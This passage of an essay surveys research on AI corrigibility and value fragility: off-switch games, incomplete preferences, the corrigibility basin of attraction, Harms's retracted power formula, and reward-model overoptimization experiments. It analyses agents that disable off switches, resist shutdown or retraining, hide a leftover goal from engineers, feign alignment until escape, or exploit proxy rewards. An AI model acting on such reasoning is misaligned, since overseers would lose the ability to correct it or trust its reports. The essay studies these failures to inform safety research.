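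The deference score depends only on whether the agent waits for the human to decide, and the agent knows for certain whether it has waited. It doesn't have to approve of the human's reasons, because its score is the same whatever the human decides.

Nayebi proves that every optimal agent in this game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its side effects. If the designer has to learn the scores from data, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning, and this limit is looser when the gaps between the weights are narrow. Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, but in that case the chance of a violation is bounded, not zero.

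Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the single-round criteria for corrigibility and still have a negative expected effect on the task. Nayebi's agent has an expected task score of at least zero if the human stops every action that they expect to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average.

### Having no preference about being switched off

Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the risk-aversion proposal, suggests giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good. Adding one paperclip to either of two equally good outcomes would make the agent prefer that outcome, but adding one to an outcome in these pairs wouldn't.

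As Hudson describes the proposal, the agent compares only histories of the same length. Suppose it can use up five clips' worth of wire disabling its off switch, which would make it more likely to run for ten days instead of one.

| Plan | Clips if it runs for one day | Clips if it runs for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Disable the switch | 95 | 995 |

A maximiser would disable the switch, giving up five clips for a better chance of making 1,000. Thornley's agent doesn't compare the two columns. Within each column, disabling the switch gives it five fewer clips, so it leaves the switch alone.

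Hudson objects that the agent may perform worse at its task and that it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. For example, if a breakdown counts as ending a history early, the agent might refuse to spend five clips on a repair that would keep it running, for the same reason that it refuses to disable the switch. And a plan with a one in a million chance of running for ten days gets the same score in the second column as a plan that is certain to run that long, provided both would make the same number of clips.

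The usual argument for goal preservation does not apply to Thornley's agent. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that Thornley's proposal works by making the agent unable to compare some options, so no single utility function represents its preferences. For the same reason, the retained share of an early shutdown relative to a long run is undefined. Hudson points out that changing an agent's goal resembles shutting it down and replacing it with another agent. If a designer treated a goal change as a shutdown, Thornley's agent would have no preference about whether the change came on the first day or the tenth.

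### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent that is unsure what objective to pursue has a different reason to accept correction, because people may know something it doesn't. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, formalizes this. The agent wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

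Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its planned action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always recognises a bad action and stops it, waiting for the human's decision is worth 6. The agent doesn't need a reward for obedience, because it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome.

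Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more confident.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

At 99% confidence, the agent expects to do better by ignoring the human. With these payoffs, it waits only if the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the agent is wrong. If the human never errs, the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain, and any loss from delay would then make it act.

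Clark likewise limits the result to well-calibrated agents, whose confidence matches how often they are right, and to humans who decide rationally. An agent that considers its objective settled goes back to treating human control as a threat. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* notes that giving the human more information, or the agent less, can sometimes make the agent less willing to wait, because waiting itself conveys information.

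It may be acceptable for an agent to stop deferring to people once it has learned exactly what they want, because it would then overrule them only when they are mistaken by their own standards. But the agent may become certain of something wrong. Suppose engineers want 30.00 mm clips but tell the agent that the right length is 30.03, 30.04 or 30.05 mm and ask it to find out which. After enough questions, the agent settles on 30.03 mm. If the engineers then try to add 30.00 mm to the list, the agent has the usual reason to resist, because it was only ever unsure which of the listed lengths was right.

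Soares and colleagues illustrate this objection with an agent designed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. It accepts corrections to its beliefs about satisfaction but not to the goal of maximising it. Making the agent uncertain about that goal too would help only if the designers also chose the right rule for resolving the new uncertainty.

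While this agent is uncertain about the right length, it values a near miss. If it thinks 30.00 mm and 30.05 mm are equally likely to be right, a 30.05 mm clip is worth 0.5 to it, even if the tolerance is tiny. A correction from 30.00 to 30.05 mm is then useful evidence about what its objective was all along. Once it is sure that the right length is 30.00 mm, the 30.05 mm clip is again worth nothing to it.

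### What neutrality about an edit leaves unchanged

Apart from uncertainty, the remedies that designers can build in get the agent to accept a change without making it see any merit in the new objective. Compensation covers the loss, the transformation pays the same for an action whatever the update contains, Nayebi's agent earns its deference score by waiting, and Thornley's agent doesn't compare an early shutdown with a late one. An agent that is merely neutral about an edit has no reason to tell its engineers that its target is wrong. Soares and colleagues want corrigible agents at least to report broken safety measures, and preferably to help with corrections. (An agent whose only goal is to be corrigible might do so, but that is a different design.)

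Making an agent neutral about edits to its own objective doesn't make it value other agents' objectives. A controller that values only 30.00 mm clips, but has a compensating term that makes it neutral about edits, would let its engineers change its target to 30.05 mm. Until they did, it would still place no value on the neighbouring factory's 30.05 mm clips and would still have a reason to take the neighbour's steel.

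A tolerant objective remains useful as a fallback. If the mechanism that makes the agent neutral fails, the agent goes back to judging the edit by its original objective. The sharp controller then has 100,000 clips to protect, while the graded one has the equivalent of only 5,000.

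## Whether a nearly corrigible agent helps to correct itself

Engineers have to get methods such as compensation right when they install them. If the compensating term is slightly too small, the agent again has a reason to resist edits, and nothing about the agent tends to correct the term. Some researchers hope for an agent that wants to be corrected and would help its builders fix it if they got it slightly wrong. A near miss in this objective might then repair itself, whereas value fragility predicts that a near miss in most objectives is close to worthless. The figures for clips, weights and flaws below are invented.

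### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and keep control of it. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same resting place, such as all the points in a bowl from which a marble rolls to the bottom.

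Christiano's agent tries to do what its overseer wants in the short term, and the overseer wants it to accept correction. It switches off when somebody presses the off button because the overseer wants it off, so the designer doesn't need a delicate balance of incentives. The agent doesn't need an accurate picture of human preferences to do this. It is fairly easy to predict that people want the off button to work and would object to being misled, and Christiano expects smarter agents to be better at such predictions.

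Christiano bases his argument for a basin on the successors an agent would build. Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, so they pass on any distortion in their goals. His agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to crossing a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

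In the earlier chain, each controller aimed 0.05 mm higher than the last, so the target was off by 0.50 mm after ten replacements. If each controller instead asks the engineers to check its new target, and each check removes half of the total error, the error after a check never exceeds 0.05 mm, however many replacements there are. The engineers' corrections can therefore be quite inaccurate, but drift becomes dangerous if it makes the controllers less willing to ask for checks.

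Christiano's argument requires that the agent not defer merely as a means to long-term goals it happens to share with the overseer. If it does, a slight difference between their goals makes them adversaries, because deferring no longer serves the agent's goals. He was also sure that some small changes to a mind would lead it away from corrigibility, and he thought designers should build agents whose likely errors aren't of that kind. He granted that an agent that learns corrigibility from examples may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that its corrigibility doesn't protect against this.

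### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, built on this idea in *0. CAST* (2024), where CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". He argues that developers should train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. He thinks a single, fairly simple property lies behind obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down or modified. An agent with this property, roughly, treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to keep its principal able to fix it.

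If the principal asks such an agent for coffee, it checks that the cup won't burn anybody and that nobody will mind losing the coffee, and then brings it. It would also build a biological weapon if the principal asked for one, after checking repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences. Harms accepts this as the proposal's greatest weakness. The agent has no morals of its own, so what it is used for depends on who gives the orders.

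Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal because an AI will defend its other goals. An AI trained to be equally corrigible and ethical will learn some crude version of ethics. It may then protect that version from its developers, and even deceive them, for ethical reasons. Harms also disagrees with Christiano's hope that corrigibility will follow from trying to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the AI's idea of those preferences gives too much weight to happiness. Revealing the flaw would please its overseers now, but it would also lead to a future with less happiness, which the AI counts as a loss. Harms doesn't think the AI would necessarily reveal the flaw.

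According to *0. CAST*, corrigibility is nearly the only useful goal that doesn't lead an agent to protect it from change. Harms compares possible goals to a landscape and an AI to a marble that training throws onto it. Most of the landscape is flat, so the marble stays where it lands. For example, an AI that puts 60% of its weight on paperclips and 40% on staples may make only paperclips, but it keeps its interest in staples in case they become easier to make. Human values are a tiny spot on the flat ground, so a marble that lands beside them stays there. The ground around corrigibility slopes towards it, because an agent that mostly wants its principal to be able to change it will mostly cooperate when the principal asks it to become more corrigible.

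Even if a goal gives an AI no reason to preserve itself, a slightly different goal can be dangerous. Harms imagines an AI called Sleepy-Bot that wants only to switch itself off, and doesn't care whether it stays off. Even a very powerful Sleepy-Bot would probably just switch off. But adding one condition, that it *stay* off, would give it a reason to get rid of anybody who might switch it on again. So Harms's argument requires that agents with goals near the target tend to move toward it, because the absence of self-protection at the exact target isn't enough.

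Harms also described an opposing force. Training that makes an AI more competent teaches it to protect itself from interference, which is sensible when the interference is a power surge. The same habit could make it resist its engineers, so training might move it away from corrigibility. He calls corrigibility "anti-natural" in this sense. In 2024 he didn't know which force would be stronger, and he knew of no published experiment that measured the second.

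### Which part is slightly wrong

Whether a nearly corrigible agent helps to correct itself depends on where its error is. Suppose a controller wants to do what its engineers want, but believes they want clips of 30.03 mm when they want 30.00 mm. When the engineers complain, the controller changes its target at once, because it made 30.03 mm clips only to please them. It can correct its mistaken belief because its deference to the engineers is intact.

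Now suppose the controller knows exactly what the engineers want, but training has left it with a slight preference of its own for 30.05 mm clips. Telling it more about the engineers' wishes doesn't help, because the fault is in how much weight it gives them, and it uses that same faulty weighting to judge any proposed repair.

Let the agent's utility be

$$U = 0.9D + 0.1L$$

where D is how deferential its future behaviour will be, and L is the number of crates of 30.05 mm clips it expects to make. The engineers propose a correction that would raise D by 0.1. The agent values this improvement at 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If the correction means one crate fewer, the agent values the loss at 0.10 and refuses. If it means half a crate fewer, the loss is worth only 0.05 and the agent accepts.

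An agent that is 90% devoted to deference can therefore refuse to become more deferential. The table shows the largest loss that agents with different weights would accept in return for the same correction.

| Weight on deference | Weight on the leftover goal | Most crates it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9 |

A higher weight on deference helps, but no weight guarantees that the agent will accept correction while L has no upper limit. Even the last agent in the table would refuse a correction that stopped it from eventually filling a million crates. A cap on the leftover goal would solve this, but engineers can't easily cap a goal they don't know the agent has. The agent is also likely to accept most corrections, because they don't interfere with the leftover goal, and to refuse the one that would remove it.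 The engineers would then see a long record of cooperation even though the agent would refuse the correction needed to fix it.

A defender of the basin can reply that the calculation leaves out the refusal itself, which is a large failure of deference because the agent turns down a direct request from its principal. If refusing lowers D by 0.5, it leaves the agent 0.45 worse off. Accepting the correction that loses a whole crate leaves it only 0.01 worse off than before the engineers asked, so it accepts. On this view, a mostly corrigible agent lets people change it because that is most of what being corrigible means.

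The reply holds as long as the engineers know what to ask for. An agent that would be 0.01 worse off after the correction would prefer that they never proposed it, and it can prevent the proposal by hiding its leftover goal. Whether it does so depends on whether its idea of deference includes volunteering its faults. If hiding a fault lowers D by 0.3, the agent loses 0.27 to avoid a loss of 0.01, so it discloses the fault. If training taught the agent that deference means obeying orders, hiding the fault doesn't lower D, and the agent stays silent. A small difference in what the agent counts as deference can therefore matter more than a large difference in its weights.

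In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that an agent that is 90% corrigible may want to help people fix the other 10%. But he has also said that a corrigible agent has to understand that it might be misaligned, and that an agent with even a 1% drive towards something else could conclude from this that it should pretend to be aligned until it can escape.

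A deferential AI can also become less deferential after training. One critic of the basin argument imagined an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants, so it studies what she cares about. It learns how much she loves her best friend, and it comes to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what would happen if the supervisor turned against the friend, and it resolves to obey her in everything except acting against the friend. Each step comes from the AI's wish to serve her, but the AI ends up with an exception that it wouldn't want her to remove.

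The argument for a basin of corrigibility describes an agent that starts out corrigible and drifts away. Its defenders must show that such an agent would notice the drift, and also that an agent that was never fully corrigible would become more so. Ordinary training gives some assurance about a quantity engineers can measure, because it keeps reducing the measured error. Engineers have no such measure of corrigibility, so the basin depends largely on the agent monitoring itself with faculties that may be flawed.

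### What testing leaves behind

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) accepts that engineers would find and fix many faults in a nearly corrigible AI. But he expects them to run out of faults they can detect before they reach the main problems.

He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that you can test only on a lake. The early versions leak, drag in the water or react badly to certain loads, and you fix these problems until the ship passes every test you can run. But your customer wants a ship that will survive a storm in the middle of the ocean after ten years of wear. To promise that, you have to estimate the greatest stress that waves can cause, test whether each part can bear it, and allow for salt, rust and human error. Fixing only the problems you found on the lake won't make the ship strong enough.

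In Gillen's analogy, the lake is a laboratory where the AI controls little and hasn't thought much about itself. The storm is the situation after the AI has helped to run ten large research projects, designed approved improvements to itself, learned to avoid its usual mistakes, and thought hard about why it does what it does. He gives human examples of faults that might first appear at that stage. A person may have a desire that they never notice until they are in a position to satisfy it. Another may drop habits that pleased their parents and teachers after examining them carefully. A third may behave well by imagining a mentor's approval, but only on matters where they think the mentor knows more than they do, so the imagined approval stops guiding them once they know more about everything.

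Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which 80 show up in laboratory tests and 20 appear only later. If each round of testing removes half of the visible faults, then after seven rounds fewer than one of the 80 remains on average, but all 20 of the others are still there. The test results are now almost perfect, so the engineers have almost no visible faults left to learn from.

Gillen thinks this problem is worse in machine learning than in shipbuilding. The easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour stops, but the engineers don't know whether they have removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. The AI may not be able to tell them either. A well-meaning AI could report problems it has noticed, but it would be guessing about its own future, much as the researchers are. Changing the AI slowly and testing it throughout doesn't reassure Gillen,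 because an AI that does research better than people may know when somebody is testing it. Reading its written reasoning might reveal worrying thoughts, but he expects developers to retrain it until those thoughts no longer appear.

One reader asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI is starting to run into these problems and reports them as it goes. Gillen accepted that this was possible, but thought many changes would be too sudden for that, because a person usually disowns a habit as soon as they see what is wrong with it. The reader replied that people take years to change habits, and that those who lose their religion often do so in stages, with doubts long before the end. Gillen found this a decent analogy, with the engineers as the pastor trying to catch the process early, but he still expected an AI that can rewrite itself and has much more at stake to change faster.

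Another reader thought an agent that reasoned well would correct itself. If people tried to shut it down when the agent was almost certain they wouldn't want to, it should conclude that it had missed something about them and look for new explanations. Gillen answered that the faults an agent would correct this way were never the important ones. The toy case supports him, because an agent with a leftover goal isn't mistaken about what the engineers want, so better reasoning has no such mistake to repair.

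Gillen concludes that this route is almost certain to fail. His confidence comes from an exercise in which he takes a theory of how an AI might work internally, lists the faults that every available test would miss, and judges how likely each one is. He recommends that readers repeat it with their own theories. He also admits that it can mislead, since people looking for faults may invent implausible ones, or miss real ones because they keep picturing the design as it was intended to work. His argument gives good reason to expect hidden faults, but much less reason to assign any particular probability that one of them will be fatal.

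### What Harms withdrew

In November 2025 Harms announced that he had found serious flaws in his proposal. They affected the picture of the basin, the hope of correcting an AI step by step without better theory, and his formula for measuring corrigibility.

The problem with the basin is how to measure closeness between minds. Harms arranged possible minds by how corrigible they are, which puts a nearly corrigible mind next to a fully corrigible one. You could also arrange them by how much engineers would have to change to turn one into the other. The two arrangements need not match, because a small change to a mind may greatly affect its corrigibility, and even a slightly more corrigible mind may have to be completely different.

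To show that this is possible, he supposes that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. An AI lab with a very good network would then be near the bottom of the basin on one map but far from it on the other, because the last step requires a new architecture. His plan had always allowed for such large changes, and each might throw the AI out of the basin. One reader replied that engineers could take care to return the AI to the basin, or might get far enough with small adjustments. But the reader also feared that training would reward flattery slightly more than honest deference, in which case even small adjustments could lead the wrong way.

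Conversations with Gillen and another researcher, John Wentworth, persuaded Harms of the second flaw. Harms compares the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. You take it apart, put it back together, and the noise stops, but you can't be sure the fault is gone. With an ordinary engine, you can find out by running it. Using a very powerful AI could be an irreversible mistake, so the engineers would need a theory to work out what else to check.

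### The formula that rewarded ruin

Harms's formula was meant to capture how much power a person has, so that an AI could be corrigible by maximising its principal's power. The idea was that you have power if things go better by your standards when you act on your own values than when somebody else's values guide your actions. In a simplified form that he uses to explain the mistake, the formula is

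$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\right]$$

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, picked independently from the values that people might have. The function f gives the outcome that the AI brings about. Its first input is the values the person really has, and its second is the values the person's action expresses. The mistake arises as follows:

1. In the first term, the action expresses v, and v also scores the outcome. The AI does well here by giving people what their actions ask for.
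2. In the second term, the action expresses v′, but v still scores the outcome. This is the baseline for having no power, and the formula subtracts it.
3. The person's real values are v′ in both terms. So in the first term their action usually expresses values they don't have, and in the second it always expresses values they do have.
4. An AI that can tell these situations apart can treat them differently. It obeys when the action and the values differ. When they match, it makes the outcome as bad as possible, because a worse baseline gives a higher score.
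5. Real people usually act on their own values, so the AI would usually make things as bad as possible.

Harms had thought the AI couldn't do much damage through the second term, because it sees only v′ there and wouldn't know how to thwart v in particular. He overlooked outcomes that are terrible under almost any set of values.

Suppose people want either clips or staples, with equal probability. Getting the product they want is worth 1, getting the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1 to everybody.

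| | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same (half the time) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ (half the time) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average score | 0.5 | 1 |

The ruinous AI gets twice the score of the obedient one. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel whatever the AI does, so the formula includes no penalty for ruining the world of somebody who acts on their own values. Like the flipped sign in Tomasik's example, this slightly wrong objective is far worse than an unrelated one.

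The obvious repair is to delete the second term, so that the obedient AI scores 1 and the ruinous one scores 0. But Harms worries that when a person's instructions are unclear, an AI maximising only the first term would serve whatever values are most typical. If most of those values favour gaining power, the AI might gather power on the person's behalf before finding out what the person meant. Harms considered a more complicated repair that keeps the minus sign, but he wasn't satisfied with it and abandoned the formula.

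Harms had warned from the start that the formula almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility, and his argument for making corrigibility the only goal never depended on it. The mistake is still bad news for anybody hoping to express corrigibility as a formula. None of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed it, though Harms says few of them checked the mathematics. He found it more than a year later while working on a toy problem. He concludes that people should be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values.

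### What remains of the hope

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target for a very capable AI. It is simpler than human values, so developers have less to get exactly right, and he has a more plausible account of how they could recover from getting it slightly wrong. He also still thinks mixing it with other goals is a mistake. But he believes it would be wiser not to build such an AI until people understand alignment much better. Aiming for corrigibility might give developers room to learn from their errors if they also had a good theory of what would change when they deployed the AI. He expects developers without such a theory to make an AI that looks safer and safer without becoming safer.

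McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment*, is more hopeful. He expects a period in which an AI behaves corrigibly in situations like those it trained on, but not in some unusual ones. A sensible principal would keep it away from unusual situations and make full corrigibility the priority. This may be a reason to slow down or stop making AIs more capable, but McCluskey doesn't see how it could justify giving them a different goal. He reads Gillen's objection as a claim that alignment is hard in general. If full corrigibility proves very hard to reach, he thinks an AI slightly more capable than humans would help people see the danger and agree to slow down.

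McCluskey also answers a worry Harms raised about oversight. A preschooler can't judge an adult's plans, even if the adult sincerely wants the child to correct them, and people may be in the same position with a superintelligent AI. McCluskey replies that the child's other options are worse, since a preschooler would hardly do better at training an AI to have good values. The child also doesn't need to follow every detail. If you trust your mechanic to be honest, you can take his advice about wheel alignment without understanding it. People would still have to judge whether the AI is honest, which McCluskey thinks is no harder for a corrigible AI than for one with values of its own. The toy case suggests that judging honesty may be the hardest part, because an agent that hides a leftover goal can be honest about everything else.

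In a review below *0. CAST*, McCluskey says the basin metaphor describes a real advantage imperfectly, and that a better metaphor would show the advantage as weaker and less reliable, but still important. One reader of his essay objected that he had changed the question from whether corrigibility has a good chance of success, as Harms had originally claimed, to whether it is safer than the alternatives. The reader added that if the faults appear only once the AI is too powerful to correct, its corrigibility until then is no better than successful deception.

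McCluskey's comparison and Gillen's warning are compatible. An engineer who has to choose a goal for an AI today could accept McCluskey's argument and choose corrigibility. But deciding whether to build the AI at all requires knowing how likely the hidden faults are to be fatal, which can't be learned from a comparison between goals.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. In his interview with Wiblin, Harms suggested training models for corrigibility alone and measuring how strongly the pressure towards self-protection pulls them away from it. He also wanted short scenarios for testing how models respond, and studies of whether people agree on which responses are corrigible. He said that essentially nobody had tried any of this at the time.

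## What trained AI systems show

The experiments Harms wants would measure how well training can make a model corrigible. A more basic question is whether trained systems have objectives sharp enough for the earlier arguments to apply. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until it produces text they approve of. Researchers can't read an objective directly from those numbers, so they have to infer it from the model's choices. The worked examples below use invented figures unless a source is named.

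### Testing for a sharp objective

Suppose a language model seems to favour summaries of exactly 100 words. A tester offers it a choice between a certain 101-word summary and a gamble that yields an exact one with probability p and otherwise no summary. The value of p at which the model switches to the gamble is the share of an exact summary's value that the 101-word summary retains. A model that switches at 1% has a sharp objective, and one that switches only at 99% tolerates an extra word. The tester can repeat the offer with summaries of 110 and 150 words. The switching point falls gradually if the objective is graded, but drops suddenly at the band's edge if the objective has an acceptance band.

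The tester can also propose changing the model's target to 101, 110 or 150 words and record what the model would give up to prevent each change. A model with a sharp objective would give up as much to prevent a change to 101 words as a change to 150.

Instructions complicate both tests. If a user asks for exactly 100 words, the model may reject a 101-word answer because the request was sharp, regardless of the model's own preferences. The tester would have to vary the instructions and look for preferences that stay the same.

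Watching a model in ordinary use is a poor substitute for these tests. Suppose a scoring rule agrees with what users want on an average of 999 out of every 1,000 answers a model produces, but gives its top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A reviewer who reads 100 answers has a 90% chance of seeing no worthless ones. But best-of-n sampling, one of the simplest kinds of optimisation, draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. With 1,000 draws, it has a 63% chance of keeping a worthless answer, and with 5,000 the chance is over 99%.

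Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to competence, using the example of an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, but a very capable one could cause a disaster by maximising a flawed measure, such as one based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. A similar shift can happen during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but that superficial features dominate the score once the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of answer.

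### Whether learned values are close enough

In 2019 the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether slightly wrong values would be fatal if a machine learned them from examples. In the usual illustrations, someone writes down what people value and leaves out something essential, such as consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils, and most of what it produces looks very much like a face. She expected the errors in learned values to be similarly mild.

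Grace also thought the usual argument assumed that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its initial values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually in a world where people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors in their values faster than their influence grows. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. She didn't think it was obvious that imperfect AI would be worse than these.

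One reply to Grace was that faces may be a misleading example. If you adjust an image until a neural network responds to it as strongly as possible, you tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. Grace's learned faces look right because nobody has searched for the image that a network scores as most face-like. A powerful agent maximising a learned idea of human flourishing would be doing that kind of search.

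A defender of learning from examples answered that image collections are too limited to teach a network what people mean by a tree or a cat. The defender thought a system that could also touch things, hear them and watch how they respond would probably learn a concept of a tree much like ours. The critic accepted this for trees but not for values, and added that we would have no way to check. An engineer designing the world's largest bridge, the critic argued, would want to simulate it first even if every similar bridge had stayed up. They differed partly because the defender was predicting what would happen, while the critic was asking what anyone could verify.

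Another commenter pointed out that Grace's argument only works if the error is small. Once a system hides its real goals during training, training no longer pushes those goals towards the intended ones, so the two could be completely different.

Alexander Turner, whose theorem on satisficers appeared earlier, reviewed this debate and thought people were arguing about several claims at once. He describes value fragility as a measure of sensitivity: how much worse the outcome gets, by human standards, when somebody slightly changes the motives of the agents that shape it. The answer depends on which changes you consider and on how the agents' motives lead to outcomes. A maximiser and a quantilizer could have the same flawed picture of human values and produce very different worlds. Turner separates three questions:

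1. If the method of optimisation is fixed, which changes to the objective ruin the outcome?
2. If the errors are fixed, which arrangements of agents and institutions cope with them best?
3. Which of these systems will people actually build?

Someone who expects a single all-powerful maximiser and someone who expects many limited systems can agree completely on the first question and still disagree about whether "value is fragile". Turner illustrates the second question with recommender systems. A society that already managed the effects of machine learning well might have given these systems less control over its attention, so errors in their training would have mattered less.

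One of the critics from the original debate thought it more useful to leave the agents out and ask which measure of closeness makes values fragile. In the discussion that followed, he sketched a simple model. Near the best possible state of the world, utility is roughly

$$u \approx u_{\text{best}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^2$$

where xᵢ is how far the world has moved in direction i, and λᵢ is how much that direction matters. Moving one unit costs 0.01 if λ is 0.02, and 1 if λ is 2. An error in the objective is harmless if it moves the world only in directions with a small λ, and serious if it moves the world in the others. The critic said the model had many problems, among them presumably that it describes only small departures from the best state.

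In his essay on value fragility, Carlsmith worries that imagining AIs that want paperclips makes fragility look more likely than it is, because paperclips are a long way from human values. Developers try to make language models helpful, harmless and honest. Suppose a model ends up with slightly wrong concepts of all three. Carlsmith finds it much less clear than in the paperclip case how hard the model would have to optimise, and in what situations, before it behaved very differently from a model with the right concepts. The two might behave similarly if they optimised only mildly among familiar options. He suspects that extreme optimisation matters mainly because it makes their behaviour diverge, and he leaves open how extreme it has to be.

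### Optimising a learned proxy

Some experiments measure how much you can optimize a learned objective before it fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's score to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model. The score is a proxy for what people want, so Goodhart's law applies.

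Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them kept aside for testing.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
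3. They optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores.
4. They checked what the gold model thought of the results.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the KL divergence. With d as its square root, the gold scores fitted

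$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The original model's average score is 0, and α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so gold scores declined less when models were optimised against them. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

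For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-n formula then gives these scores.

| Answers drawn | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

According to the formula, drawing 150 answers raises the score well above the original model's, but drawing 24 million gives only the same score as the original model. Drawing more than that gives a lower score.

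Noise in the proxy explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, but not why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so noise alone would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the actual fall happens mainly because the proxy is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

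"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both models' gold scores peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and the larger model exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two sizes and, according to the paper, none of the models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between what people mark as better and what they want.

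*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of human preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

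### More data, and other curves

Grace's argument suggests that a system with more examples should learn a better proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much further a proxy can safely be optimised when it is trained on more examples. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

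That peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. In the theoretical model Aouad and colleagues use to explain this, the possible gain is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\min(K, \log M)}$$

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. (This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons from one prompt carry over to another.) If K is much smaller than log M, the developer misses possible improvements. If it is much larger, the developer risks optimising errors in the proxy.

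More data helps, but slowly. If the peak gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. This formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the peaks when the comparisons were free of noise, and about 95 to 96% when random noise had reversed about a third of them. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave tests with human preferences and with training for later work.

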